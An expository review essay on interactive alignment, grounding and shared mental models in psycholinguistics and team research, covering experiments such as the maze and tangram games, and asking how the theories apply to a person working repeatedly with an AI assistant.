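# Shared mental models and interactive alignment in repeated human–AI interaction

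## The question and the research behind it

People who repeatedly talk or work together come to use the same words, refer to things more briefly, and expect the same things of the task and of each other. Psychologists who study conversation call the shared wording "alignment", and those who study teams call the shared expectations a "shared mental model". Both groups based their theories on interactions between people. Many people now do a good deal of their daily work with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and it is unclear how much of the theory applies there.

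Suppose an analyst at a museum writes a weekly report on visitor numbers with the same AI assistant for a month. On the first Monday she tells it to leave out school groups, compare the numbers with the same week last year, put the chart above the text, and use no decimals. On the second Monday she repeats about half of these instructions. On the fourth she types "do it the usual way", and the report comes back as she wanted it. This would be unremarkable between two colleagues, but what, if anything, do the analyst and the assistant now share?

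Her short instruction shows that she has changed, since she now expects something of the assistant that she did not expect a month ago. The correct report is weaker evidence that the assistant has changed, because it could have been produced in several ways. The whole month's conversation may still be in the assistant's context window, the product may have saved a note, or she may have attached last week's report, in which case any competent stranger could have copied the layout. All three would lead to the same report on the fourth Monday, but to different ones when she opens a new conversation or changes the template.

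### Three bodies of research

Research on dialogue offers two accounts of how conversation partners come to understand each other. In *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) argue that speakers align, meaning that they come to have the same mental representations, from sounds and words up to the situation model, a person's mental picture of what the conversation is about. In their theory, interactive alignment, this happens mostly automatically through priming, in which hearing or using a word or structure makes a speaker more likely to use it soon afterward. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) start from joint activities, such as playing a duet. Partners in these activities draw on common ground, which is their mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. They add to it by grounding, which means exchanging evidence to establish that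 one has understood the other.

Research on teams starts from the mental model, the knowledge a person uses to explain and predict a task, a system or a partner. Mental models are simplifications, and a useful one can be wrong. The review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) repeats an old example of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary. The habit works even though it rests on a false idea of how the machine works. According to *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas extended the concept to teams in 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinate smoothly without talking about it. The paper cites a definition of a shared mental model as knowledge that lets members form "accurate explanations and expectations for the task" and so fit their actions to the task and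 to one another. Typical cases are aircrews and medical teams. Whether the members use the same words is of little importance in this literature.

Human–AI teaming is the youngest of the fields and borrows heavily from team research. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) follows work on human teams in defining a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* adds that both the person and the artificial agent must have a model of the team, and criticizes inconsistent terms and a lack of effective measures. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues describe human–AI teams as frequently underperforming, and blame poor team cognition and inadequate mutual understanding. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) draw a useful distinction between human mental models,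 machine representations, and the observable compatibility of what people and machines do. When they write that an agent "understands" something, they mean only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces.

### What "shared" means

Pickering and Garrod treat sharing as similarity. Two partners are aligned if their representations match, whether or not either of them knows it. Alignment differs from coordination, which ballroom dancers achieve by fitting their movements together. Similarity saves work because a speaker whose picture of the situation matches the listener's can say whatever comes most easily, and it will usually be easy for the listener too, without the speaker keeping track of the listener's mind. Pickering and Garrod call the overlapping information implicit common ground. They grant that people could communicate without it. One person could picture a maze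 as a set of shapes, know that the other pictures it as a network of paths, and translate every time. They consider this "wildly inefficient", and think people should model their partner deliberately mainly when a conversation runs into trouble, or in cases like deception.

Using similar words does not guarantee a shared understanding. Two people can talk about "John" for some time before discovering that they mean different Johns.

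Clark and Brennan require more than a match. Imagine that the analyst and a human colleague have each decided, separately, that school groups do not belong in the report. Their views are the same, but neither can safely leave the point unsaid, because neither knows that the other agrees. What they lack is mutual knowledge, and written out in full it never ends: both know that the groups are to stay out, both know that both know it, both know that both know that both know it, and so on. Nobody could check all of that. The philosopher David Lewis gave a finite version in 1969, which in outline runs as follows. A proposition *p* is common ground for two people if there is some basis *b*, such as an agreement or an event they both witnessed, and

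1. both have the information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to both that both have this information;
3. *b* indicates to both that *p*.

For the analyst and her colleague, *b* might be their conversation on Monday. This works only if both of them still have access to that conversation.

People establish such a basis in conversation through grounding. Clark and Brennan divide a contribution into a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. For example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies "have a car?". Alan has uttered his question but hasn't yet succeeded in asking it, because Barbara hasn't shown that she understood. He says "yeah", and only her answer, "no", settles that she did. Evidence of understanding can also be as slight as a nod, an "uh huh" or continued attention.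 People stop seeking evidence when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. This criterion varies with the purpose of the conversation and is different for directory assistance than for gossip.

In team research, mental models count as shared when they are compatible. *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, by Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, gives the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a navigator who runs the radar. The pilot probably does not need to know in detail how the radar works, but does need to know when crucial flight information is missing from the radar scope, so as to supply it. The two should know different things, but each one's expectations must fit what the other will need and do. However, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus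 observe that researchers usually score a team's shared mental model by how similar the members' individual models are. Since the definition concerns expectations that let people coordinate, a team with a sensible division of knowledge could in principle meet it and still score badly.

The three senses diverge more with the museum's assistant than they do between colleagues. Compatibility is the easiest to check, because the report is either right or wrong. Similarity is much harder to check. Researchers can't inspect even a person's mental model directly, so they infer it from behaviour or from what the person reports. Comparing it with the internal state of a computer program requires a second, different kind of inference. Appearances are most misleading for mutual recognition. When a colleague says "sure, the usual way", the reply counts as evidence because the colleague could have asked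 what was meant and didn't, but a language model can produce the same words with no record of the earlier Mondays.

In AI research, "alignment" also refers to fitting AI systems to human purposes. Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025) note in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* that some writers use it to mean that a model follows instructions better, and others that it respects human or social values. Both meanings differ from the psycholinguistic one, and a system can be aligned in either of these ways without being aligned linguistically, or the reverse. For example, if an assistant starts writing "footfall" for visitor numbers because the analyst does, that is no evidence about whether it would invent a figure to please her. Below, "alignment" on its own always means linguistic alignment.

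### What a language model can retain

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. To produce a reply, the system uses the weights to compute a likely next piece of text from the text it has received, adds that piece, and repeats. The weights ordinarily do not change during use. The museum's assistant runs on the same weights on the fourth Monday as on the first, unless the developer has released a new version in between for reasons unrelated to the analyst. Developers may later train a model on conversations with users, but the resulting change affects everyone who uses that model, not just the analyst.

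The content of the context window, which is the text and images a model can take into account when it produces a reply, can change from one reply to the next. Within a conversation, the application normally supplies the earlier turns along with each new message, so an assistant can "remember" an instruction from an hour ago because it is still part of the input. The window has a limited size, so in a very long conversation the application may have to drop or summarise the oldest material. A new conversation starts without any of the earlier material unless something puts it back.

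Some products have persistent memory, which means they store notes or past conversations and return them to the context window in later sessions. The model's weights don't change; the assistant behaves differently because it receives different text. Between the analyst's first Monday and her fourth, the product selects what to store and later what to retrieve, and she may see neither selection. Lindley and colleagues had this problem when they worked with agents and a large shared store of files. They found it hard to know what was "in" an agent's context, and therefore what common ground they were acting on. The Monday on which the analyst explained her preferences is available to the assistant as Lewis's basis *b* only if some record of it is in the current context window. The section "What carries over from one session to the next" covers the evidence on how well memory products perform.

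A month of Mondays working together changes a human colleague even if nobody writes anything down. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes mental models as held in long-term memory and slow to evolve. The colleague could not recite the first Monday's instructions and will have forgotten some of them, but would carry the habit into a phone call, a different office or a related task. The assistant has the exact wording of whatever is in its context window, but retains nothing else from that month.

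### Four questions for any comparison

Given these differences, we can't assume that a finding about human pairs also applies to people interacting with AI. Four questions help in judging whether it does.

*Do both sides change?* When two people converge, one or both may have changed, and measuring how similar they are at the end doesn't show who did. The analyst may have done all the adapting, by learning which phrases get her the report she wants. That would be skill with a tool, like the calculator habit. Lindley and colleagues make a related complaint that work on explaining AI systems to their users is often one-sided, because the person learns about the AI while the AI keeps no model of the person. The assistant may also do all the adapting, by copying its user's vocabulary while the user carries on as before.

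*Does the change depend on this pair's history?* Two analysts who have never met will both call a chart a chart because they share a language and a kind of work. Clark's tradition calls what they can take for granted on that basis communal common ground. Personal common ground comes from experiences two particular people have had together, and it includes conceptual pacts, which are temporary agreements between two partners on how to view and name something. A language model's general knowledge can stand in for communal common ground, so the month of Monday sessions matters only to the personal kind. The natural check is to remove the history, or substitute another pair's, and see whether anything is lost. If an assistant with no record of the analyst interprets "the usual way" equally well, the month contributed nothing on the assistant's side.

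*Can each side rely on it?* The phrase saves the analyst effort only if she is entitled to expect the assistant to act on it as she means it. For the assistant, this means acting on the phrase when its context gives the phrase a meaning, and asking when it does not. Reliance is hard to demonstrate. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that experiments on common ground often fit a simpler theory in which the information matters but its being mutual does not, and that to show an effect of common ground, an experimenter has to hold the information constant and vary only whether it is common. By that standard, an assistant that gets the report right because the format is in its context window has shown that it can use the information, but not that it made any difference whether the information was common to it and the analyst.

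*Does it last?* An arrangement may last until the end of the conversation, until next Monday, past the release of a new model, or through a change in the task, and it may pass some of these tests and fail others. Persistence is also not good in itself. Lindley and colleagues' central argument is that shared access to information does not guarantee a shared basis for action, because goals and plans can stay on file while their significance changes. If the museum's director decides in the fifth week that school groups should count after all, the stored note to leave them out is wrong, even though both parties can still read it. A colleague who sat in the director's meeting would know that without anyone editing a file, but the assistant will go on leaving the school groups out until the new decision reaches its context window.

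## How speakers in conversation come to talk alike

Two people who discuss the same thing for a while tend to come to use the same words for it, and often the same kinds of sentence. Pickering and Garrod's theory of interactive alignment explains this by a mechanism that neither speaker has to intend or notice. The theory grew partly out of an experiment Garrod ran in the 1980s.

### The maze game

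Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, had pairs of Glasgow students play a computer maze game. The players sat in separate rooms and saw the same maze of boxes joined by paths, but each could see only her own position and goal. Gates blocked some of the paths. To open them, a player had to get her partner to step on a box marked only on her own screen, so the pair could hardly win without telling each other where they were and where to go. The 29 pairs played 56 games and produced 1,396 descriptions of locations.

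Players described locations in four ways. Most often (37%) they gave a path from some landmark, as in "go two along and two up". They also named a point on a grid, such as "C 4" (23%), or picked out a line of boxes and then a place on it (23%). The remaining 17% of descriptions relied on shapes, as when one pair called the boxes that stuck out on the right-hand side of their maze "right indicators". Each kind of description goes with a different way of seeing the maze, so Garrod and Anderson could treat the descriptions as evidence of the players' mental models as well as their vocabulary.

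For 20 of the pairs, the researchers could compare a first game with a second. Both players favoured the same kind of description in 10 of these pairs in the first game and in 19 in the second. The students as a group were also changing their habits, as descriptions by shape almost died out and grids and lines became more popular. But two players picked at random from different pairs would have agreed about 28% of the time in the first game and 29% in the second. That agreement would have risen more if everyone had simply been drifting toward the same better method.

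The players seldom came to talk alike through explicit negotiation. Garrod and Anderson found such negotiation ("imagine it as a grid") in only 15 games. In nine of these it came after the pair had finished a whole game, and in the other six it came after an average of seven descriptions. Even then, only 59% of the descriptions that followed in the same game fitted the negotiated scheme.

Garrod and Anderson proposed that players instead followed a simple rule, which they called output/input co-ordination. Under this rule, each player describes their position using the same scheme they needed to understand their partner's last description. If both players do this, they will soon be using the same scheme, but if they apply the rule rigidly, they can never improve that scheme. Some pairs got around this by falling into the roles of leader and follower. In one transcript, player B changed the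 scheme as he liked and queried any description of A's that didn't fit, while A did most of the adapting and queried nothing. By the end, both were using grid coordinates.

Another weakness of the rule is that two players can exchange a description successfully while using different grids. The central box of a five-by-five grid, for example, is "C 3" whichever corner a player counts from. Each player assumes the other is using the same scheme until some description fails to make sense.

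### From a rule to a theory

In 2004 Pickering and Garrod extended this idea from ways of describing a maze to every level of language. To understand "I'm two along", a player has to activate the words, their grammar, and a picture of the maze in which one counts along from some starting point. This activation takes a while to fade, so when her turn comes, those words, that grammar and that picture are easier to reach than the alternatives, and she is more likely to use them. This process is called priming. Pickering and Garrod argue that it involves no "decision box" between hearing and reuse, and that conversation relies mostly on it.

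Pickering and Garrod's account of priming from one person to another depends on parity, the assumption that people speak and understand with the same mental representations. If people used separate representations for each, hearing a sentence form would not make it easier to say. Pickering and Garrod acknowledge that parity is controversial, but it would explain why people can finish each other's sentences grammatically.

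There is evidence that speakers match each other at several levels. Speakers pronounce a word less clearly when they repeat it, and Bard and colleagues found that the loss of clarity was just as great when their partner had said the word before. When Levelt and Kelter asked Dutch shop assistants "At what time do you close?", the assistants tended to answer "At five o'clock". When asked "What time do you close?", they tended to leave out the "at". Speakers can also match in how they see a scene while their words differ. When two people face each other and one says "on the left", meaning her own left, Schober found that her partner would later describe a similar place as "on the right", meaning his. He had adopted her habit of speaking from one's own point of view, which a count of shared words would have missed.

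The levels are also linked, so a match at one level encourages matches at others. People are more likely to say "the sheep that's red", instead of "the red sheep", after hearing "the goat that's red" than after hearing "the book that's red". The grammar is more likely to carry over because "sheep" and "goat" are related in meaning. In the model that Pickering and Garrod favour, each word is connected to the constructions it can appear in, and using a word and a construction together strengthens their connection.

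These links are supposed to take speakers from shared words to a shared understanding. Maze players who had begun to count "rows", as in "the fourth row", tended to say "the bottom line" rather than "the bottom row", as though "row" now meant one particular thing. Partners who keep reusing each other's expressions with the same meanings will come to draw on the same situation model without discussing it. However, most of Pickering and Garrod's examples of spreading connect words with grammar or with word meanings. They rely heavily on the maze game for evidence that alignment spreads to the situation model.

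When partners match at all levels at once, they produce routines, expressions that become more or less fixed for the length of a conversation. Pickering and Garrod give the example of someone referring to "the previous administration" in a political discussion. The first time, the speaker chooses the words with some care and the listener has to consider what they might mean. After a few repetitions, both treat the phrase as a name and stop considering alternatives. Horse-racing commentators talk as fast as they do by relying on stock phrases such as "X is in the lead", which they have built up over a career, whereas on this theory conversation partners build theirs within minutes. In 1994, Garrod and Doherty had found that a small community of maze players settled on one scheme and used it more consistently than isolated pairs did.

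Matching sometimes fails. In one maze transcript, two players both said "two along", but one was counting boxes and the other the links between boxes. They needed more than forty turns to sort it out. They used a kind of repair that Pickering and Garrod consider almost as basic as priming. A listener checks whether what he heard fits his own picture of the situation. If it doesn't, he repeats it as a question or rewords it ("two along from the bottom, which side?"), leaving the speaker to resolve the problem. Neither of them has to work out what the other is thinking. Pickering and Garrod regard that as an extra step that takes effort, and point to seven-year-olds who kept copying their partner's type of description even when they hadn't understood it. Older children and adults were twice as likely to try a new one.

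The claim that all this is automatic drew objections at once. Shintel and Nusbaum (2004), in *Dialogue processing*, replied that even the most basic processes of speech perception use mental resources, so alignment could hardly be effortless. Pickering and Garrod restated the theory in 2006 with automatic processes still at its centre, but they also discussed how speakers decide not to align. They later added that each partner predicts what is about to be said, and that alignment comes partly from the match between their predictions. Their 2021 book, *Understanding Dialogue*, still begins with the maze game, and its opening chapter, *The Challenge of Dialogue*, describes how players become aligned in both their understanding of the situation and their language. The book places this alignment within a "shared workspace", in which the partners jointly monitor and control the conversation, and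 it gives monitoring a larger role than the 2004 theory did.

### The scripted partner

Maze players could have been matching each other on purpose, since people easily notice which words a partner uses. Grammar is a better test of unintended matching because speakers are rarely aware of which sentence form they choose. Branigan, Pickering and Cleland (2000), in *Syntactic co-ordination in dialogue*, therefore looked at two forms with the same meaning, "the cowboy offering the banana to the burglar" and "the cowboy offering the burglar the banana".

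Each of 24 participants sat across a divider from a partner, who they believed was another participant but who worked for the experimenters. The experimenters told them that the study was about how well people communicate when they can't see each other. The two took turns describing picture cards, each with a verb printed on it, and finding the card that the other had described. The partner read from a script, which used the "to" form for half of the critical pictures and the other form for the rest. Each of these scripted descriptions came directly before a picture that the participant could describe in either form. Many other pictures, which offered no such choice, separated the critical ones.

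When the two pictures called for the same verb, participants used the "to" form in 86% of their descriptions after hearing it and in 31% after hearing the alternative, a gap of 55 percentage points. When the verbs differed, the figures were 65% and 39%, a gap of 26 points. The smaller gap is the more important result, because repetition of the verb can't explain it. The larger gap fits the idea that matching words promotes matching grammar. Earlier experiments with people who produced sentences on their own had found an average effect of about 12 points. Pickering and Garrod suggest that people in conversation are more susceptible because they have to be ready to speak at any moment. In a follow-up that they cite, people who overheard a description copied its grammar less than people the speaker had addressed.

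This is strong evidence that hearing a form makes a person more likely to use it, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Only one speaker could adapt, because the other followed a script, and the participants could say only their descriptions and "please repeat". The experiment also provides no evidence on whether people who use the same grammatical forms understand each other any better.

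### Whether talking alike helps

If alignment makes conversation succeed, pairs who align more should do better at tasks that depend on talking. Researchers have tested this with the Map Task, a collection of recorded conversations in which one person describes a route on a map and the other tries to draw it on a map with some different landmarks. The closer the drawn route is to the original, the better the pair has communicated. Reitter and Moore (2007), in *Predicting Success in Dialogue*, found that repetition of words and grammar in the first five minutes reliably predicted how well the pair would do. Reitter and Moore (2014), in *Alignment and task success in spoken dialogue*, again reported a link between alignment and success.

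These results support Pickering and Garrod, but the repetition that predicted success was slow adaptation over the course of the conversation, not the short-term priming that Branigan and colleagues had measured from one turn to the next. The correlation also doesn't show that repetition helped the partners succeed. Because repetition was measured early, the finished map can't have made them talk alike, but two attentive people might both pick up each other's phrasing and draw a good map without the phrasing having helped.

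Fusaroli and Tylén (2015), in *Investigating Conversational Dynamics*, asked whether alignment is the right thing to measure. Partners in a good conversation often need to do different things, as when one asks and the other answers, or one supplies information and the other decides. The researchers called this complementary organisation interpersonal synergy and compared it with alignment in the same recordings.

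Their 16 pairs of Danish speakers completed 1,472 trials of a visual task. In each trial, two displays of striped patches flashed one after the other, each for less than a tenth of a second, and one display contained a patch with slightly stronger contrast than the others. Each person privately chose which display they thought contained it. If they disagreed, they discussed it for as long as they liked and gave a joint answer. Fusaroli and Tylén scored each pair by dividing its joint sensitivity to contrast by that of its better member, so a score above 1 meant that the pair did better together than its better member would have done alone.

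They then looked for stretches of talk that recurred. For alignment, they counted stretches that one partner repeated from the other. For synergy, they treated the whole conversation as a single text and counted recurring stretches regardless of who said them. As a baseline, they counted how often each person repeated their own words. In each case they computed the average length of the recurring stretches and measured how varied the lengths were using the entropy −Σ *p*(*l*) ln *p*(*l*), where *p*(*l*) is the share of recurring stretches that have length *l*. Entropy is low if people always repeat single words and high if they sometimes repeat a word and sometimes a whole sentence.

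In word choice, alignment accounted for about 25% of the differences in score between pairs and synergy for about 45%, after adjusting for the number of predictors. Self-repetition accounted for almost nothing. In tone of voice, alignment and synergy each accounted for 31%. In the rhythm of speech and pauses, synergy accounted for 31% and alignment for nothing. Adding alignment to a statistical model that already included synergy did not improve the model.

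Alignment predicted success, but a broader measure, synergy, usually predicted it better. The two measures overlap, though, because synergy counts recurring stretches across the whole conversation, including those one partner repeats from the other. The analysis also rests on only 16 data points, one per pair. Still, the result counts against the simple view that more copying means better conversation, since two people who both keep saying "I'm not sure either" are perfectly aligned but no nearer to an answer.

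### Real conversations and chance pairings

The most serious challenge concerns whether people copy each other's grammar at all in ordinary conversation. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, examined two large collections of everyday British conversation, recorded by people who carried tape recorders. The smaller had 6,616 turns by 92 people, with the grammar analysed by hand, and the larger had 95,169 turns by 2,020 people, analysed by computer. For each turn, they calculated how much of its grammatical structure also occurred in each of the other speaker's previous turns, up to five turns back, from 0 for no match to 1 for an exact repeat.

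Such a score means little by itself, because English has a limited stock of common words and constructions, and any two sentences will share some of them. To find out how much overlap arises without any interaction, Healey and colleagues built fake conversations by keeping one person's turns in their original order and replacing the other person's replies with turns drawn at random from elsewhere in the collection.

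One of their examples shows how raw similarity can mislead. A speaker remarks, "it looks a good vehicle yeah". The real reply, "it does very handy", scores 0.12 for shared grammar. The random reply, "oh we must try it it was so good grilled", came from somebody talking about food, yet it scores 0.33 and also shares more words with the remark.

Healey and colleagues then compared real and fake conversations, adjusting for the number of shared words, since shared words tend to bring some shared grammar with them. The adjustment is fair to Pickering and Garrod, because if hearing a partner's sentence primes its grammar, real conversations should show more grammatical matching than fake ones with the same overlap in words. Instead, the real conversations showed less. In the turn directly after the partner's, where priming should be strongest, grammatical similarity was below chance by 0.024 in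 the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger. In the larger one, it no longer differed from chance by the second turn back. People didn't repeat their own grammar more than chance either. The differences are small, but they are the opposite of what priming predicts, and they appear in both collections despite different methods of analysing grammar. In a separate corpus study of children and adults, Grimm also found that adults matched each other's grammar in adjacent turns less often than chance would predict.

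Healey and colleagues explain this by the purpose of replies. People do repeat each other's words, though less than one might think (about 9% of words in the larger collection, 3 percentage points above chance), but they put them into different sentences to disagree, correct, elaborate or joke. For example, when one speaker mentions that it is Eileen's anniversary, the other says "Oh bugger Eileen!", repeating the name but not the grammar.

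One reply is that free conversation differs from joint tasks. Healey and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 study by Reitter, Moore and Keller, who found grammatical repetition above chance when people described routes to each other, and below chance in telephone conversations on set topics. This difference makes sense because partners in the maze game and the picture game have to say the same kind of thing turn after turn, so reusing the last speaker's form saves effort, while in a chat about Eileen it would be odd. Another reply is that an average over all grammatical structures could hide priming in some of them. Healey and colleagues accept this possibility, and point out that the two forms in the cowboy sentences are rare in ordinary talk, which may make people more likely to repeat them. But they also report that researchers who looked for repetition of those forms in unstructured conversation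 found none.

These replies defend the experimental results but weaken the theory. Pickering and Garrod presented alignment as the basic mechanism of ordinary dialogue, which they regard as the most natural form of language use. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that people converge when they do a repetitive task together, and more clearly in words and ways of describing things than in grammar. That claim still covers many situations, such as an analyst requesting the same report every Monday.

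The dispute also shows that a chance baseline has to fit the claim. Garrod and Anderson compared partners with players from other pairs, which kept the task but removed the shared history, so they could show that convergence depended on the partner. Healey and colleagues used random replies, which removed the topic as well as the history, so they had to adjust for shared words. Fusaroli and Tylén compared their conversations with randomly shuffled versions of the same material. Shuffling destroys the order that any speech has, so real speech will score above that baseline almost regardless of what the partners do. For two partners working on a task, the most informative control is usually the pseudo-pair baseline, which combines contributions from two different pairs at the same task. Researchers have since applied it to AI agents (see "Why AI models keep describing at length, and what changes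 it").

### What the theory requires of a partner

Pickering and Garrod's account requires little of a conversation partner. The partner must use the same representations to understand and to speak, and must become more likely to use a form it has just processed. It must also notice when something it hears doesn't fit its own understanding of the situation, and raise the mismatch with the speaker. Unlike Clark's account of grounding, theirs doesn't require the partner to keep track of what the other person knows. The partner also doesn't need to know that anything is shared, and the basic mechanism doesn't require any history before the present conversation.

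A language model seems to fit much of this description. It uses the same weights to process a user's text and to produce its own, and a word the analyst has just typed can become more likely in the reply. The model's words can also prime her, whether or not there is a mind behind them. "How people and language models adjust their wording to each other" looks at whether the two sides do converge.

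Even if they do, the theory would not necessarily apply. For Pickering and Garrod, shared wording matters because connections within each speaker's mind carry the similarity from words to grammar to the situation model. A program might reuse a word only because words often recur in the texts it was trained on, and its replies would look just as aligned.

Repair is the more practical difficulty. The maze players discovered that they meant different things by "two along" because one of them stopped and asked. An assistant that always picks a plausible reading and carries on would remove the signal that repair depends on. If the analyst writes "summer" to mean the school holidays, while the assistant counts June to August, they can use the word for weeks before a total looks wrong to her.

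## How two people settle on names for things

Pickering and Garrod treat repair as a fallback for when priming has left speakers with different pictures of the situation. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues give it a larger role. They argue that every successful reference includes a sign of understanding, even if only an "okay", and that two people come to use the same name for a thing because each has let the other know that the name is acceptable. They developed much of this account by recording people who had to talk about shapes that had no names.

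### The tangram game

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students at tables with an opaque screen between them. Both had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, a black figure made from seven geometric pieces. Many of the figures look vaguely like people or animals, but none has an ordinary name. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then shuffled the cards and the same pair played again, for six rounds in all. Psychologists call this kind of task a reference game.

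In one round, a director described a figure as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left and looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" rather than just saying "okay" and placing a card. The director could tell from her question that his description hadn't worked, which figure she had in mind, and how she saw it. He laughed and agreed, and she said "okay". In the next round he left out the hat and called the figure "the guy pointing to the left".

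In Clark and Brennan's terms, the director's description was a presentation, which the matcher replaced with her own instead of accepting. More often, matchers kept the director's description and asked for more detail. When one director said "person putting a shoe on", the matcher repeated "Putting a shoe on?", and the director added that the person faced left and seemed to be sitting down. Both had then accepted the longer description. Directors also corrected themselves before the matcher could object. In each case, the pair kept revising the description until both were satisfied.

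In the simplest case, the listener accepts a description by letting the conversation move on. In doing so she claims to have understood, but she may be mistaken or pretending. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that she has reasons to pretend. Objecting to a phrase that the speaker obviously thought was good enough may offend him or make her look slow, and it adds an extra turn for both of them. How much she can let pass depends on the grounding criterion, which was high for tangram players because they needed to get every card right. That helps explain why they checked so much.

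Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose that partners minimise their combined work, from the first mention of a thing to the final acceptance, a principle they call least collaborative effort. Older theories assumed that speakers look for the shortest phrase that will pick out the right thing. The director could have spent a minute composing a description of the hat figure that nobody could misunderstand. It was less work for the pair if he said something rough and let the matcher improve it, because she knew better than he did what she could recognise. The principle also explains why people knowingly give inadequate descriptions. In one recorded conversation, a speaker who couldn't remember a name started with "the tall redhead that lives across the street from Larry" and kept adding details until the listener broke in with "Oh Gina!"

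### From 41 words to eight

In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director called it "the ice skater". Overall, the eight pairs also shortened their descriptions over the rounds.

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
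| Figures placed after one description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
| Figures for which the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |
| Figures for which the matcher added a detail and asked if it was right | 37% | 2% |
| Figures for which the matcher proposed a different description | 10% | 0% |

The pairs did not pay for this with mistakes, as they misplaced only 2% of the cards over the whole experiment.

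Descriptions got shorter partly because fewer cards remained as a round went on, so it took fewer words to single one out. In the first round, descriptions became about 4.6 words shorter with each card placed. In the sixth round, the cards ran out just as fast, but descriptions shortened by only 0.4 words per card. By then, their length depended mainly on what the pair had already agreed.

The pairs also changed how they described the figures. In the first round, directors often said what a figure resembled and then listed its geometric parts to be safe. By the sixth, 77% of references used the resemblance alone. A resemblance describes the whole figure in a word or two, whereas a list of parts, such as "a diamond on top and a square", leaves the matcher to put them together. Directors didn't all see the same resemblance. The figure that one pair called an ice skater was a ballerina to another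 pair and "a person with a leg sticking out back" to a third.

Eight pairs is a small sample, and the experiment had no condition in which people described the figures repeatedly without a partner. In earlier work, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found that speakers shortened their descriptions less when they talked into a tape recorder than when they talked to a listener who could answer, so practice alone doesn't account for the shortening. An online version of the game with 83 pairs has since reproduced the shortening. Descriptions grew more stable within each pair and more different between pairs, as expected if each pair builds on its own history.

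The effort of grounding also depends on the medium. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a study in which one person told another how to assemble a water pump, by telephone or by typing. Those on the telephone more often made sure that the other person had found the right part before going on. Typing makes such small checks slow. But people who type can reread what the other person wrote and revise their own message before sending it, as Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) note in their review of this research in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*.

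### Conceptual pacts and overhearers

People have to invent names for tangrams. In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, Susan Brennan and Clark (1996) studied how people name things that already have common names. A director who has to distinguish a sports car from a station wagon will call the first "the sportscar". If the sports car is the only car in the next set of pictures, the shorter "the car" would be enough, but directors tended to keep saying "the sportscar". They were more likely to do so the more often the pair had used the name.

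Habit alone does not easily explain why directors who got a new partner for the later pictures went back to the plain name more often than directors who kept the same partner. Brennan and Clark concluded that the two partners had made a conceptual pact to think of the car in a certain way. Saying "the sportscar" proposes that way of thinking, which the partner may or may not accept. Partners simplify a pact as they go along and abandon it when it stops being useful.

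If partners tailor names to each other, the names should work less well for anyone else. Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, tested this by adding a third person to the tangram game. This overhearer heard the partners' conversation and tried to arrange the same figures, but couldn't speak. In one experiment the overhearers listened to recordings, and in another they sat in the room. They made more mistakes than the matchers even if they had listened from the beginning, and those who started in the third round did even worse.

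The director and matcher had stopped discussing a figure as soon as the matcher recognised it, so an overhearer who needed one more detail never got it. This suggests that understanding takes more than hearing the same words. In later studies, though, strangers who heard other people's descriptions did far better than chance, so the names were not a private code. A figure called "the ice skater" usually does look somewhat like one. Strangers also did better when they heard the descriptions in their original order than in reverse, so anyone who follows the history can learn some of what a pair builds up.

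### When a partner drops the name

Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) observe that much of the research since then has examined what happens when people keep using an agreed name or switch to another, and whether it matters who does it. The experiments track listeners' eyes as they hear an instruction to move one of several objects. The time a listener takes to look at the right object indicates how easily she understood the name.

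In 2002, Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar were the first to test whether listeners link a name to the speaker who introduced it. Their listeners heard instructions from two speakers, one live and one recorded. They found an unusual object about one and a half seconds faster if it already had a name, and it made no detectable difference which speaker had introduced the name. In a further experiment, listeners learned to call one picture "the sportscar" and another "the carnation". When they then saw the car and the flower side by side and heard "car", many glanced at the flower, because "carnation" also begins with "car" and they no longer expected anyone to say plain "car". They did this just as much when the speaker had just arrived and couldn't have known about either name.

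Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, studied what happens when a speaker renames an object that has no obvious name. Listeners worked face to face with a speaker and got used to a name such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a new speaker asked for the object again, using the old name or a different one such as "the silver pipe". Listeners found the object equally quickly under the old name, whoever said it. They took about 0.29 seconds longer to find it under the different name when the original speaker used that name than when the new speaker did.

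The delay makes sense if listeners expect a partner to keep to the agreement. When somebody who has been saying "the shiny cylinder" suddenly asks for "the silver pipe", listeners naturally guess that they want something else. A newcomer has made no such agreement, so a new name from them doesn't suggest a different object. Children between three and five reacted in much the same way in a similar study by Matthews, Lieven and Tomasello, and often protested aloud at the new name. They were most confused when the original speaker had changed it, but some complained about the newcomer too.

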